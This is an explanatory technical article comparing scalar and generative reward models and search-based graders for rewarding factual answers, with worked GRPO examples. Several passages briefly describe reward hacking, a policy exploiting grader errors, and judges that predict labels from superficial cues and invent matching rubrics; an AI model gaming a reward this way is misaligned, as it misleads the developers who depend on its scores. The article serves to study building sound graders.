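# Generative reward models that check answers by retrieval, compared with scalar reward models

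## The problem of rewarding factual answers

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of text. Most developers then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a grader scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be an ordinary program, such as a suite of tests for computer code. When a program can't grade the answers, developers use a reward model, which is usually also a language model. Some reward models output only a number. Others write out a judgement, and some of these search for documents first. The model being trained is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the action is the whole written answer.

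Factual accuracy is hard to reward in this way. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two early-2025 models trained heavily in step-by-step reasoning, on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. Their rates of hallucination (false or unsupported statements) were on average 10 and 13 percentage points higher than those of comparable models without the reasoning training. The paper attributes this to training that concentrated on mathematics and code and passed over factuality. The comparison alone cannot confirm this hypothesis, but it would make sense, because reinforcement learning improves what can be graded.

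### Sampled answers and the group average

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, sampled at random from its own probabilities so that they differ from one another. The grader gives each answer a reward. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

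A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of answers in the group. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative advantage. A clipping rule stops the update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction. An older algorithm, PPO, needed a second network about as large as the policy to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves a good deal of memory. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and the accuracy of its 7-billion-parameter model on a competition mathematics benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

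Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model called Beam, includes a training question about when the photographer Herman Leonard opened his own studio in Greenwich Village. The reference answer is 1948. If the policy samples four answers and one is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Sampled answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
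|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 1946 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 1950 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 1953 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The advantages depend only on differences in reward within the group, so adding the same bonus to all four answers would not change them. If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, points out that such groups are common even when the grader makes no mistakes. Before training, Reflection sampled 16 answers to each candidate question of this kind and threw out the questions on which all 16 earned the same reward.

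The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation produces large advantages in groups where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation in those groups is small. One right answer among 64 gets an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1.73 for one among four. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use that form. Leaving it out weakens the signal from hard questions on which a single sample happened to succeed, and those may be the questions most worth learning from.

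Most implementations add one more term. The KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) charges the policy for drifting away from a reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The quantity to maximise becomes

expected reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

and one can estimate the divergence by averaging, over answers that the policy writes, the log-probability under the policy minus the log-probability under the reference model. The charge is heavy where the policy puts a lot of probability on text that the reference model would hardly ever produce. The coefficient β sets the exchange rate: a large β holds the policy near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep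 the Skills*, who trained two models against retrieved documents, used 0.001 for the larger and 0.003 for the smaller.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as the most common defence against reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting the grader's errors instead of answering better. The paper reports better results with another method, and some large training runs have dropped the penalty altogether. The penalty limits how far the policy can follow a wrong reward but does not correct that reward, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues, so the grader itself still has to be accurate.

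### What the grader has to go on

Code and mathematics are the easy cases because a program can check the answers. For competitive programming, Reflection runs the policy's submission on stored test inputs and gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, it extracts the final answer and uses SymPy, a symbolic algebra library, to compare it with a stored answer, so that two ways of writing the same number count as equal.

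Even answers in maths and code take some care to check. Reflection's engineers had to make their checker treat sqrt(13) in plain characters as equal to its typeset form, and fix a fault that let wrong answers through. *TinyV* (2025) attributes most rejections of correct answers to ordinary words in the answer or the stored solution, which matching rules handle badly. Test suites have the opposite weakness, since a wrong program can pass every test. Gupta and Joshi report that success rates on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, fell by as much as 28.9% when researchers increased the number of tests 80-fold.

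The mathematics checker already relies on a reference answer, which is a known correct answer. For many questions, no simple rule can reliably compare an answer with the reference, so a language model compares them. For example, if the reference is 3.5 m/s, the model must decide whether to accept 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s. Reflection found that its judging models were inconsistent in such cases and rewrote the questions to specify the units and precision. For questions that require web searches, it uses a sequence of checks. An exact match earns the reward immediately. Otherwise, an answer earns nothing if it is longer than both 150 characters and 4.5 times the length of the reference, which discourages the policy from listing several candidates. A language model judges the remaining answers.

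A strong model checks answers well when it has a reference answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tested 13 model-based graders on 168 mathematical answers, and GPT-OSS-120B reached 95.24% agreement (160 of 168). That set is small and fixed, though. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) also found that model-based graders were more accurate than rules on fixed sets, but easier for a policy to exploit during training.

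Reflection generated questions like the one about Herman Leonard from web documents and used search to verify the reference answers in advance. The policy receives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and 0.5 for abstaining (saying that it does not know). A policy with a 30% chance of being right therefore averages 0.3 by guessing and 0.5 by abstaining, so guessing has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 50%. This scheme depends on each question having one short answer that can be looked up beforehand.

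If the prompt is "Tell me about Herman Leonard's life and work", the policy might make fifty separate claims about dates, places, record labels and friendships, and a different fifty in the next sample. Nobody can prepare a reference answer, because nobody knows which claims will need checking until the policy has made them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out that no deterministic procedure can accurately verify such a long answer, that human checking is slow and expensive, and that a language model judging from memory is prone to the same hallucinations as the policy. There is also no complete list of the relevant facts, so a grader can estimate what share of the claims is true far more easily than it can tell what the answer has left out.

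The same difficulty appears in professional work. Reflection notes that a report or presentation usually has no simple unit test, and that the finished document must make sense and have evidence behind it.

A grader can still look things up after the answer is written. One established approach, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues build on, splits the answer into single claims and checks each against search results. Chen, Asai and colleagues instead compare the entire answer with a set of documents and give a reward of 1 only if they find no contradiction. Both designs use retrieved text in place of the missing reference answer. Retrieved text is less reliable than a good reference answer because, although a few passages may settle the question, they may also address only part of it or concern a different person.

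### How retrieval finds passages

Retrieval means finding the pieces of a large collection of text that are relevant to a query. The system cuts documents into passages, often called chunks, and indexes them ahead of time. In keyword retrieval, the index lists the passages that contain each word, much like the index at the back of a book. Given a query as a string of words, the system scores each matching passage and returns the k passages with the highest scores, called the "top k".

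The standard keyword score is BM25. For a query Q and a passage D it adds up one term for each query word q:

score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(q) · f(q, D) · (k₁ + 1) / (f(q, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / avgdl))

Here f(q, D) is the number of times the word q occurs in passage D, |D| is the passage's length, and avgdl is the average passage length in the collection. IDF(q) is a weight that is larger for words found in fewer passages, so "Leonard" counts for far more than "the". The constant k₁, typically between 1.2 and 2, makes each further occurrence of a word add less to the score, and b, typically 0.75, reduces the advantage long passages get from their length. (The k in "top k" is a different number.) The BM25 score doesn't depend on word order or on how close together the words are.

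Embedding-based ranking compares texts by meaning instead of spelling. A neural network, trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, converts the query and each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The system then ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the query's. This can find a passage about a photographer "setting up his own premises downtown" for a query about opening a studio, even though BM25 would have hardly any shared words to match. However, a passage about a different photographer's studio in the same neighbourhood may also lie very close to the query, and checking facts depends on the name and the year. Many search systems combine the two methods.

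Chen, Asai and colleagues used retrieval inside a grader. For each training prompt, they collected up to ten web pages through Google, and they discarded prompts that yielded fewer than three. They split the pages into 512-token chunks, indexed them with BM25, and retrieved the top eight for each answer. The judging model therefore receives at most about 4,000 tokens of evidence, and it doesn't see a refutation that appears only in a lower-ranked chunk.

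### False accepts and false rejects

A grader that passes or fails answers can make two kinds of error. A false accept passes a wrong answer, and a false reject fails a right one. Gupta and Joshi, who call these false positives and false negatives, define the false accept rate as the share of wrong answers that pass and the false reject rate as the share of right answers that fail. They cite measurements for two graders on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker had a false reject rate of 10.4% and no false accepts, while a language model had a false reject rate of 16.2% and a false accept rate of 33.6%. At those rates, in a batch of 500 right and 500 wrong answers, the rule-based checker would fail 52 right answers and pass no wrong ones, while the language model would fail 81 right answers and pass 168 wrong ones.

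| Grader | Right, passed | Right, failed (false rejects) | Wrong, passed (false accepts) | Wrong, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 448 | 52 | 0 | 500 |
| Language model | 419 | 81 | 168 | 332 |

Of the 587 answers that the language model passes, 168 are wrong, or 29%. That share depends heavily on how often the policy answers correctly. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers were right and the grader's error rates stayed the same, the language model would pass about 84 right answers and 302 wrong ones, so nearly four in five rewards would go to wrong answers. A grader with tolerable error rates when half the answers are right can therefore reward mostly wrong answers on hard questions, and for long factual answers there is no rule-based checker to use instead.

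Scoring long answers also requires a definition of "wrong". An answer with one false claim out of fifty is wrong under the all-or-nothing rule of Chen, Asai and colleagues, but 98% right under a rule that averages over claims.

If the grader falsely rejects 1948 in the example of Herman Leonard's studio, all four answers get a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. If it accepts 1948 but also falsely accepts 1950, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, and each of the two answers gets an advantage of +1. The update then reinforces both years equally, and reinforces 1948 less than it would with correct grading. If the grader makes both errors, 1950 gets the advantage of +1.73 that 1948 should have received, and the update makes 1948 less likely, along with the other two answers.

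## Scalar scores and written verdicts

A scalar reward model reads a question and an answer and outputs one number, with no written reasoning. The number can fall between pass and fail, so the four answers about Herman Leonard's studio could receive four different rewards. A generative reward model writes out a judgement, and a program extracts the reward from the text. Most models of both kinds look nothing up and rely on what training has stored in their parameters.

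### Learning a score from preferences

At each token of a text, a language model computes a long vector called the hidden state. Its last layer normally turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. To build a scalar reward model, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, developers remove this last layer and attach a linear layer with a single output:

r(x, y) = w · h

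Here x is the question, y is the answer, h is the hidden state at the final token, and w is a vector of learned weights.

People find it hard to say that an answer deserves 2.3 points, but they can usually say which of two answers is better. The training data therefore consists of pairs, each with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l to the same question. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

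P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the whole network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the model scores the preferred answer 2 and the other 1, the gap of 1 implies a 73% probability that the preferred answer is better, and the loss is 0.31. If the model reverses the scores, the loss is 1.31.

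| Preferred score minus rejected score | Implied preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

The size of the gradient that pushes a pair's two scores apart equals one minus the implied preference. It is about fifteen times as large for a pair in the top row of the table as for one in the bottom row, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

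Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, because the loss depends only on the gap between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt separately. A score of 2 on one question and 1 on another does not show that the first answer is better. This is a problem for a rule such as "accept everything above 1.5", but not for GRPO, which subtracts the mean score of answers to the same prompt.

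### Strengths and limits of a single number

The main advantage of scalar models is speed. A scalar model needs one pass through the network, while a judge that reasons in writing needs a further step for every token it produces. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the difference at orders of magnitude when the reasoning runs to hundreds of tokens.

Scalar scores can also show degrees of quality. Suppose the four sampled answers score 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their advantages under GRPO are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, so the policy gets a usable signal even if a strict grader would have failed all four.

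The same property can do harm when the answers are equally good. Scores of 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 produce advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies a meaningless difference. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with questions that have many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good grader should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers.

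Preference pairs suit matters of taste. People can recognise a tactful reply or a well-organised explanation without being able to write down the rule, and the loss requires only their choice as a label. A scalar model can learn these patterns from many thousands of pairs.

A scalar reward model learns few facts from preference data. Anything it knows about Herman Leonard comes mostly from the text on which the underlying language model trained. Malik and colleagues found that the choice of underlying model mattered a lot when they trained their own scalar models. On mathematics, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 outscored ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, while the choice of preference data made no clear difference. A scalar model's knowledge is fixed when training ends, so if its parameters don't hold the right year for Leonard's studio, it can give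 a high score to a fluent answer that wrongly says 1950.

### Judging in words

A generative reward model keeps the layer that predicts tokens. It takes a prompt containing instructions, the question and one or more answers, and generates a continuation. In the simplest version, the next token is the verdict, A or B, and training minimises −log π(l | prompt), where l is the label people chose and π(l | prompt) is the probability the model gives it. Most recent versions write an analysis before the verdict.

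*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pointwise from pairwise reward models. A pointwise model grades one answer by itself, with a score or a verdict such as "correct". By this definition a scalar model is pointwise, even though it learns from pairs of answers. A pairwise model reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. It can also report how much better that answer is. For example, one version of *Think-RM* (2025) outputs a number that is negative if the first answer is better and positive if the second is, with a larger magnitude for a stronger preference.

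Seeing two answers together helps a judge notice where they disagree, for instance on a year, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and the groups of 64 used in *DeepSeekMath* would form 2,016. *IRPM* (2026) avoids this problem by training a pointwise generative judge from pairwise labels. During training, it samples several judgements of the preferred answer and several of the rejected one, then computes the reward by comparing the two sets of judgements.

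### Turning a verdict into a number

GRPO needs one number per answer. The simplest way to convert a written verdict is to assign 1 if it is favourable and 0 if it is unfavourable, but this discards any information about how close the decision was.

The probability of the verdict token keeps some of that information. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe. The policy writes one extra answer by always choosing its most probable next token. The judge compares each sampled answer with this one, and the reward is the probability of the token that favours the sampled answer. This works poorly when the judge reasons before giving its verdict. For example, once the judge has written that answer B gives the wrong year, the token "A" is almost certain to follow. The reward is then close to 0 or 1, even if a second attempt at the reasoning would have led to the opposite verdict.

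A developer can measure the uncertainty in a verdict by running the judge several times. If six of eight judgements favour an answer, its average score is 0.75, but this takes eight judgements instead of one.

Wang and colleagues propose a way to convert verdicts into rewards without using probabilities. The judge compares the sampled answers with one another, and each answer's reward is proportional to its number of wins. Unlike scalar scores, which are ordered, pairwise verdicts can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method breaks such cycles by dropping the preferences with the least support across repeated votes. A variant that needs less computation compares every sampled answer with a small set of stored answers.

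To test these conversions, they trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same Llama base models and the same 40,500 preference labels. The generative model was clearly better at ranking pairs of answers, but it lost most of that lead when used to provide rewards, unless they changed the conversion. The table gives the resulting policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended chat, in the runs where the policy reasoned before answering.

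| Reward used to train the policy | 3-billion-parameter grader | 8-billion-parameter grader |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Probability of the verdict token | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Number of wins | 36.4 | 38.7 |

Choosing a better conversion improved results more than replacing the scalar model did. However, the comparison favours the generative model because, unlike the scalar model, it was also trained on explanations written by human annotators, and because counting wins takes many more calls to the judge. The main results don't include a run that turns the scalar model's scores into ranks, so some of the benefit may come from ranking itself.

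### Training the judge by reinforcement learning

A judge that writes out its reasoning can itself be trained with reinforcement learning. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *RM-R1* for pairwise judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They prompt the judge to classify the question first. For a reasoning question, such as one in mathematics or code, the judge solves the problem and then compares both answers with its own solution. For a chat question, it writes a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), explains the weights and assesses both answers against the rubric. The output must end with A or B, so the judge cannot abstain.

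RM-R1 is trained in two stages. First, it learns to reproduce stronger models' explanations of why the preferred answer was better in about 8,700 pairs. It is then trained with GRPO, with the judge as the policy. For each pair, the judge writes a group of judgements, and each earns +1 if its verdict matches the human preference and −1 if it doesn't. If six of eight match, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each matching judgement gets an advantage of +0.58 and each of the others gets −1.73.

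Reinforcement learning alone raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 85.8% to 89.5% on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs. Adding the rubrics, the classification step and the borrowed explanations raised it to 91.4%. Reinforcement learning accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement, but Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that it is insufficient by itself.

The reward depends only on the final letter, so a judge can earn +1 even if its reasons are bad. In one of RM-R1's showcase judgements, the judge compares two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. It gives accuracy a weight of 40%, then marks down the first answer for listing vision loss and painful skin lesions, which it calls untypical. Its verdict matches the label, but vision loss is a known complication of the disease, because sickled cells can block blood vessels in the retina. The rubric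 rightly put accuracy first, but the judge could only assess it from memory.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, try to grade the reasons as well. They argue that a judge rewarded only for its verdict learns to predict the label from cues such as length and formatting, and then invents a respectable rubric to match. Their judge must list the differences between the two answers, mark each as material or immaterial, turn the material ones into criteria, and only then decide. A larger model prepares a reference list of differences and criteria for each training pair. The reward is

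reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (total match score / number of reference items)

If the reference list has four items and the judge's points match two of them with scores of 1 and 0.5, the reward is 1.5/4, or 0.375, if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Listing dozens of differences doesn't help the judge, because only as many points count as there are reference items. A vague point can match only one item. The graded reward also gives GRPO a training signal when every verdict in a group is right.

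This discourages invented reasons, but the check is only as reliable as the reference list. The larger model wrote that list by comparing the two answers, and the filters kept it if the verdict agreed with the human label and the quotations appeared in the answers. If the larger model and the human annotator made the same factual error, it would pass the filters.

### Whether written reasoning cures the weakness

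Advocates of generative judges often argue that a single number is too shallow for difficult cases. Wu and colleagues found support for this in RM-Bench, a set of preference pairs sorted by difficulty. In its hard cases, the wrong answer is longer and better formatted than the right one. Among the models they compared, generative judges did better on hard cases and scalar models did better on easy ones.

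Newer scalar models weaken the argument against scalar scores. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists RM-Bench results for two generations of Skywork, a family of open scalar reward models. An older model with 27 billion parameters got 42.1% of the hard cases right, which is worse than chance. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B got 86.5%, and a version trained on 40 million preference pairs got 93.5%. Both generations output a single number, so that format can't have caused the earlier failure, and better training data is the likelier explanation.

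*RightDiff*'s 8-billion-parameter judge appears to beat every open reward model in its table because the table omits the second-generation Skywork models. The judge scores 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench. In results that Wu and colleagues compiled, the second-generation Skywork model built on the same base, Qwen3-8B, scores 93.7% and 82.6%. However, the Skywork model was trained on far more data, 20 million annotations by their account, compared with about 55,000 training examples for *RightDiff*.

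Comparisons of this kind do not separate the effects of the output's form, the computation spent on each judgement, and the information available to the judge. Wu and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of computation. They trained one 8-billion-parameter model to give its verdict either as the first token or after written reasoning, with the same question and the same two possible verdicts in both cases.

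| Test | Verdict at once | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 91.9 |
| RM-Bench | 80.3 | 88.2 |
| JudgeBench | 65.1 | 72.4 |
| Average | 77.6 | 84.2 |

Reasoning adds 6.6 points here, though the final stage of training used only the reasoned mode, which may inflate the gap. The Skywork model on the same base averages 83.2 without reasoning. Extra computation and extra training data appear to partly substitute for each other. Some hybrids use a quick score for easy cases and written reasoning for the rest.

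Chen, Li and colleagues compared training on borrowed explanations with training on answers alone, using the same data. The first averaged 79.2% over three benchmarks and the second 76.6%. With the full data set and reinforcement learning, the averages were 81.2% and 77.4%, but the training algorithm also differed in that comparison.

Having a judge write more can also make it less accurate. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write a rubric for each question before judging, and its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6%. The model wrote the rubrics from the question alone, and they often missed what separated the actual answers or imposed rigid requirements that didn't fit them. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the open model GPT-OSS-120B on RubricBench, a set of deliberately misleading pairs. It scored 59.0% with its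 own rubrics and 83.1% with rubrics written by people, so it was far better at applying good criteria than at coming up with them.

### Results by domain

On RubricBench, the scalar Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger general model GPT-5.4 have about the same overall score, but these averages hide large differences between subjects. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to compare the two answers directly. Guessing would score 50%.

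| Domain | Skywork (scalar) | GPT-5.4 (generative) | RM-R1, 7B (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 63.0 | 53.1 | 43.1 |
| Instruction following | 69.4 | 66.1 | 39.5 |
| Science and mathematics | 58.0 | 69.6 | 50.4 |
| Code | 52.0 | 64.9 | 47.2 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 56.3 | 53.8 |
| Overall | 61.0 | 61.1 | 46.0 |

The scalar model leads in chat and safety, where the right verdict depends heavily on learned preferences, while GPT-5.4 leads where a judge can work out the answer. The results Malik and colleagues report for RewardBench 2 show the same pattern. In that benchmark, the grader must find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The Skywork model had the highest average, 84.1%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% on mathematics against Skywork's 77.6%. On the questions with many right answers, the generative judge LMUnit did best, with about 90% against Skywork's 81.2%.

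On factuality, Skywork scored 84.6%, LMUnit's larger version 87.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.5%. Yue and colleagues used most of the same questions and measured 39.8% for the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 and 55.4% for RRM-32B, another judge trained to reason. The form of a model's output does not determine whether it scores well on factuality.

None of these tests covers the strongest general models of late 2026, and some may overstate how well the trained judges perform. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) found substantial overlap between RewardBench and the training sets of several reasoning judges, including RM-R1.

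Accuracy on such tests also only partly predicts how useful a reward model will be in training. Malik and colleagues trained a policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. Among reward models that started from the same line of post-trained models as the policy and learned from similar prompts, those with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Reward models built on Llama Instruct, a different descendant of the same Llama 3.1 base, often failed to improve the policy even when their benchmark scores were high. A fixed test also doesn't measure how well a grader resists reward hacking.

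### When the fact is missing

Suppose an answer claims that Herman Leonard was born in 1923 and opened the studio in 1948, at the age of 31. A judge that reasons can subtract one year from the other, get 25, and mark the contradiction without any other information about Leonard. It can catch arithmetic errors and invalid conclusions in the same way. Reasoning may also help the model recall facts it would have missed in a quick verdict.

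If the answer says instead that Leonard opened the studio in 1950, at the age of 27, the arithmetic is correct and the account is consistent. The judge can reject the answer only if its parameters contain the right year or other facts that imply it. A longer analysis may make the judge more confident, but it adds no new information.

Yue and colleagues show that a low factuality score doesn't always mean that the judge model lacks the relevant facts. They wrote a reusable judging guide for each domain, based on 100 examples, and gave it to the general model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its factuality score on RewardBench 2 rose from 69.1% to 84.4%. The guide gave instructions but no evidence about the test questions, so the model must already have contained much of the information it needed.

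RewardBench 2 is a good test of that kind of improvement, but a poor way to detect gaps in a judge's knowledge. Malik and colleagues had two language models label each answer as accurate or inaccurate and kept only the answers on which both agreed, with spot checks by people. Errors that language models don't recognise would tend to be dropped or mislabelled. A high score therefore shows that a judge can find errors other models can find, but is little evidence that it can judge claims about obscure or recent facts.

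Hu and colleagues tested the effect of access to information more directly. A language model answered each question twice, once with a relevant source document and once without, and the judge had to pick the answer written with the document. As the judge, GPT-4o averaged 54.1% accuracy from memory and 62.8% with search tools. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved only from 51.3% to 53.0%, so giving a judge a search tool evidently doesn't ensure that it uses the tool well.

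Training made a larger difference. RM-R1 scored 54.2% as released and 68.0% after further training on OpenRM's training data without search. OpenRM, which starts from a model of the same size and learned to search, reached 91.3%. The 23-point gap cannot all be attributed to search, because the two judges were also trained differently and the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs. RM-R1's improvement without search suggests that answers written with a document have a recognisable style, which OpenRM could also have learned. GPT-4o's gain of 8.7 points with no extra training is a safer indication of what outside information adds.

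A reward model that searches can output either a written verdict or a scalar score. OpenRM searches and writes a verdict, while Themis, an earlier model, searches and outputs a scalar score. RM-R1 writes a verdict without searching.

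## How a reward model checks an answer by searching

A judge that can search has to choose its queries, read the results and turn them into a verdict. SAGE (Search-AuGmented Evaluation) does this without training, using a short algorithm and a set of prompts. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025) first published the method as *TALE*, and it appeared at the ACL conference in 2026 as SAGE. They used it to evaluate finished models and did not train a policy with it. However, it passes or fails one answer at a time, so its verdict can serve directly as a reward.

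### The loop in SAGE

SAGE takes a question x, an answer y and a number of rounds N, which is 3 by default. One language model carries out every step except the search, with a different prompt for each.

1. The model writes a search query from the question alone. It has not seen the answer yet, so a wrong name in the answer can't steer the first search.
2. A program sends the query to a web search service and keeps the top three results, which typically consist of a title, a snippet of text and a web address.
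3. The model condenses the results into a short summary. The prompt tells it to stay neutral and to mention any conflict between the results.
4. The model compares the summary with the question and the answer and writes a reflection. This covers whether the evidence supports the answer, contradicts it or leaves the matter open, and what information is still missing. The prompt forbids a final decision at this point.
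5. The program adds the query, the summary and the reflection to a running record. The model uses this record to write a more specific query, for example by adding a date, a synonym or a subject area, and the next round begins at step 2.
6. After N rounds, the model reads all the summaries and reflections and gives its verdict with a brief explanation.

If E_i is the summary from round i and R_i is the reflection, the last step is

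v = judge(x, y, E₁, …, E_N, R₁, …, R_N)

where v is 1 for "True" and 0 for "False". With three rounds, the whole procedure takes ten calls to the model and three searches. It runs all three rounds even if the first one settles the question.

In the final step, the judge works from the summaries without returning to the search results. If a summary leaves out a year, the judge can't recover it unless another round finds it again. The final prompt requires the judge to put the evidence first but allows it to use its own knowledge when the evidence is inconclusive. When the search fails, the judge therefore has the same weakness as a judge without search. It can say in its explanation that it lacks information, but its verdict must be "True" or "False".

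One of the published examples shows why a second query is useful. The question is which of two tennis players, Javier Frana and Sherwood Stewart, was born first. The answer is Stewart, with birth years given as 1966 for Frana and 1957 for Stewart. SAGE's first query, "Javier Frana birthday", returns only Frana's date, and the reflection lists Stewart's as missing. The second query, "Sherwood Stewart tennis birthdate", returns 1946 as Stewart's birth year. The verdict is "True" because Stewart was the elder, and the explanation includes a note that the answer had the wrong year.

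That grade is reasonable for an answer to a short question, but it would be a flawed reward. If the answer earns a positive advantage, GRPO will make the whole answer more likely, including "1957". The explanation identifies the error, but the policy's training uses only the score of 1.

### From a search to a reward

Another of SAGE's test questions is who sings the theme song of "Half & Half", an American sitcom that ran from 2002 to 2006. The answer under test was Erica Campbell. Judges without search accepted it, but SAGE found that Melonie Daniels performed the song and rejected the answer. Badshah and colleagues report what the search found and the verdict, but not the queries, so the following run is a made-up example of how the judge could reach that verdict.

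| Step | What the model or search produces |
|---|---|
| First query | Half & Half sitcom theme song singer |
| Summary | The theme song is "You and Me", performed by Melonie Daniels. |
| Reflection | The answer names Erica Campbell, which the evidence contradicts. A second source would help. |
| Second query | "Half & Half" UPN opening theme "You and Me" vocals |
| Summary | The results again credit Melonie Daniels and do not mention Erica Campbell. |
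| Verdict | False |

The word "sitcom" matters in the first query because "half and half" can also mean a mixture of milk and cream. The third round would add little here.

In training, "False" becomes a reward of 0. Suppose the policy samples four answers, three naming Erica Campbell and one naming Melonie Daniels. The table compares SAGE's rewards with those of a judge that marks Campbell correct from memory.

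| Sampled answer | Reward with search | Advantage | Reward from memory | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erica Campbell (three answers) | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Melonie Daniels | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |

The policy's update therefore uses −0.58 for each answer naming Campbell when the judge searches, and +0.58 when it doesn't. A more lenient judge might accept both names from memory, and the policy would then learn nothing from the group.

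### Three ways to organise the search

The question about the theme song depends on a single fact, but an account of Herman Leonard's life might contain fifty claims. Three queries can't cover them unless a few pages happen to contain most of them. SAGE's judge would have to pick which claims to look up, and it would miss any error in the rest. Its advantage is that it can base each query on what it has already found. For example, if it reads that Leonard opened the studio "after returning from Ottawa", it can search next for the date of his return. OpenRM also chooses its own queries, but it was trained to do so.

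Other graders use a fixed retrieval pipeline, in which a program determines what to search for. Some of these pipelines, including two of the best-known, FActScore and SAFE, check every claim separately. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes how these two work. A language model first splits the answer into "atomic" claims, each stating one short fact. The system then gathers evidence for each claim, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports it.

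SAFE makes five Google searches for each claim, so an answer with fifty claims needs 250 searches. A language model writes the queries, but the program sets how many there are and which claim they are about. The extra searches don't always help. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that a rival method, which makes one search per claim and processes the top five results more carefully, agreed better with human annotators. In one of the paper's examples, SAFE's searches kept returning the same misleading snippets, and SAFE concluded that the film "City of God" had received 50 Academy Award nominations, when it had received four. In another, the search snippets left out context that would have confirmed a claim, so SAFE marked it as unsupported.

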